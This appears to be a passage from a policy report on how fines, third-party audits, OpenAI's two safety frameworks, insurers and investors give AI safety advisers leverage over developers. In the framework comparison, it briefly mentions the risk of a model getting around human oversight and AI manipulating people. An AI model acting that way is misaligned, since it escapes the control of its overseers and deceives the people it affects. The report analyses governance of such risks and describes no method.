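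The size of the possible fines also differs. Let *c* be the cost of following an adviser's recommendation, *F* the fine for the breach that would result from ignoring it, and *d* the chance that the authorities impose the fine. A company that cares only about money will follow the advice if

*d* × *F* > *c*

Suppose following the adviser's recommendation means a delay that costs 50 million dollars or euros. A single $1 million penalty in California would not outweigh that cost even if it were certain. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so about a 17% chance of that fine would be enough to outweigh the cost of the delay. These penalties are upper limits, and the calculation applies only where ignoring the adviser also breaks the law. California's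 penalty also brings publicity and a court case, which a company may fear more than the money.

Illinois's SB 315 also makes outside scrutiny compulsory, by requiring an annual third-party audit. If the auditor finds a breach, the state can use that finding as a starting point for enforcement. But the audit checks whether a company has complied, so it may miss a danger that neither the law nor the company's framework covers. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

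The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may have had a more immediate effect on assessors' access than either state law, since OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling the accord. But the accord is not a statute, and unless a law or contract backs it, no court can penalise a company that admits assessors and then ignores their findings.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

If a company can be punished for breaking its published promises, it has a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of promising less. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's code, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down" version of the older one and lists four important differences.

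| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legally binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | OpenAI will have third parties evaluate models "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight |
| A model that reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops further development | No promise to stop development, but no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
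| Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | Makes recommendations that inform the company's justification for accepting a risk |

The difference on outside experts has limited practical effect, because the phrase "when available and feasible" already leaves OpenAI plenty of room to decline. The difference on development matters more, because OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed from a commitment that appears only in the voluntary document. The company could have dropped that commitment without breaching the binding framework. The binding framework is fuller on one subject, the use of AI to manipulate people, but it describes OpenAI's approach there as exploratory.

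OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The newer document applies the relevant parts of that approach to particular legal duties. This division is reasonable because a company that could be fined for missing an ambitious target might never set one, and a voluntary policy lets it try unproven methods.

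The division still leaves advisers with little legal support. An auditor checking OpenAI against the binding framework could not fault it for consulting no outside experts, because the framework permits consultation but doesn't require it. The EU's code fills part of this gap for models sold in Europe by requiring independent evaluators regardless of the company's own document. OpenAI also has to present material changes to the binding framework to the Safety and Security Committee and publish them within 30 days, so the committee and the public would find out if it weakened the document further.

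### Insurers and investors

Insurers give AI safety advisers much less backing than they give INPO. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to insure against the harm their models could cause, so a developer that was refused cover would keep its right to operate. Some insurers have also chosen to avoid AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers that exclude this harm have no reason to consult a safety assessor about it.

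At least one company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, connects insurance with independent testing. The start-up, launched in 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents and insures agents that pass an audit against it. The audit looks for faults such as leaked data and harmful output in products that businesses buy. A business that wants the cover therefore has a financial reason to fix what the auditors find. But while losses from faulty customer-service agents are frequent enough for an insurer to price, it has almost no data from which to price a catastrophe caused by an unreleased model, and the damage could exceed what it could pay.

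The nuclear industry dealt with a similar problem by sharing losses among all operators and, under the Price-Anderson Act, limiting their total liability. AI developers could form a mutual insurer and make outside assessment a condition of membership. But with so few members, one very large claim could bankrupt the insurer, and each company would have to trust the others with much information about its models.

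Investors can use securities law to put pressure on a developer once its shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do. If an outside assessor reports that a model is more dangerous than the company has told shareholders, the shareholders may have grounds to sue. But the law protects them from misleading statements, so it doesn't stop a company from taking a serious risk that its filings describe accurately.
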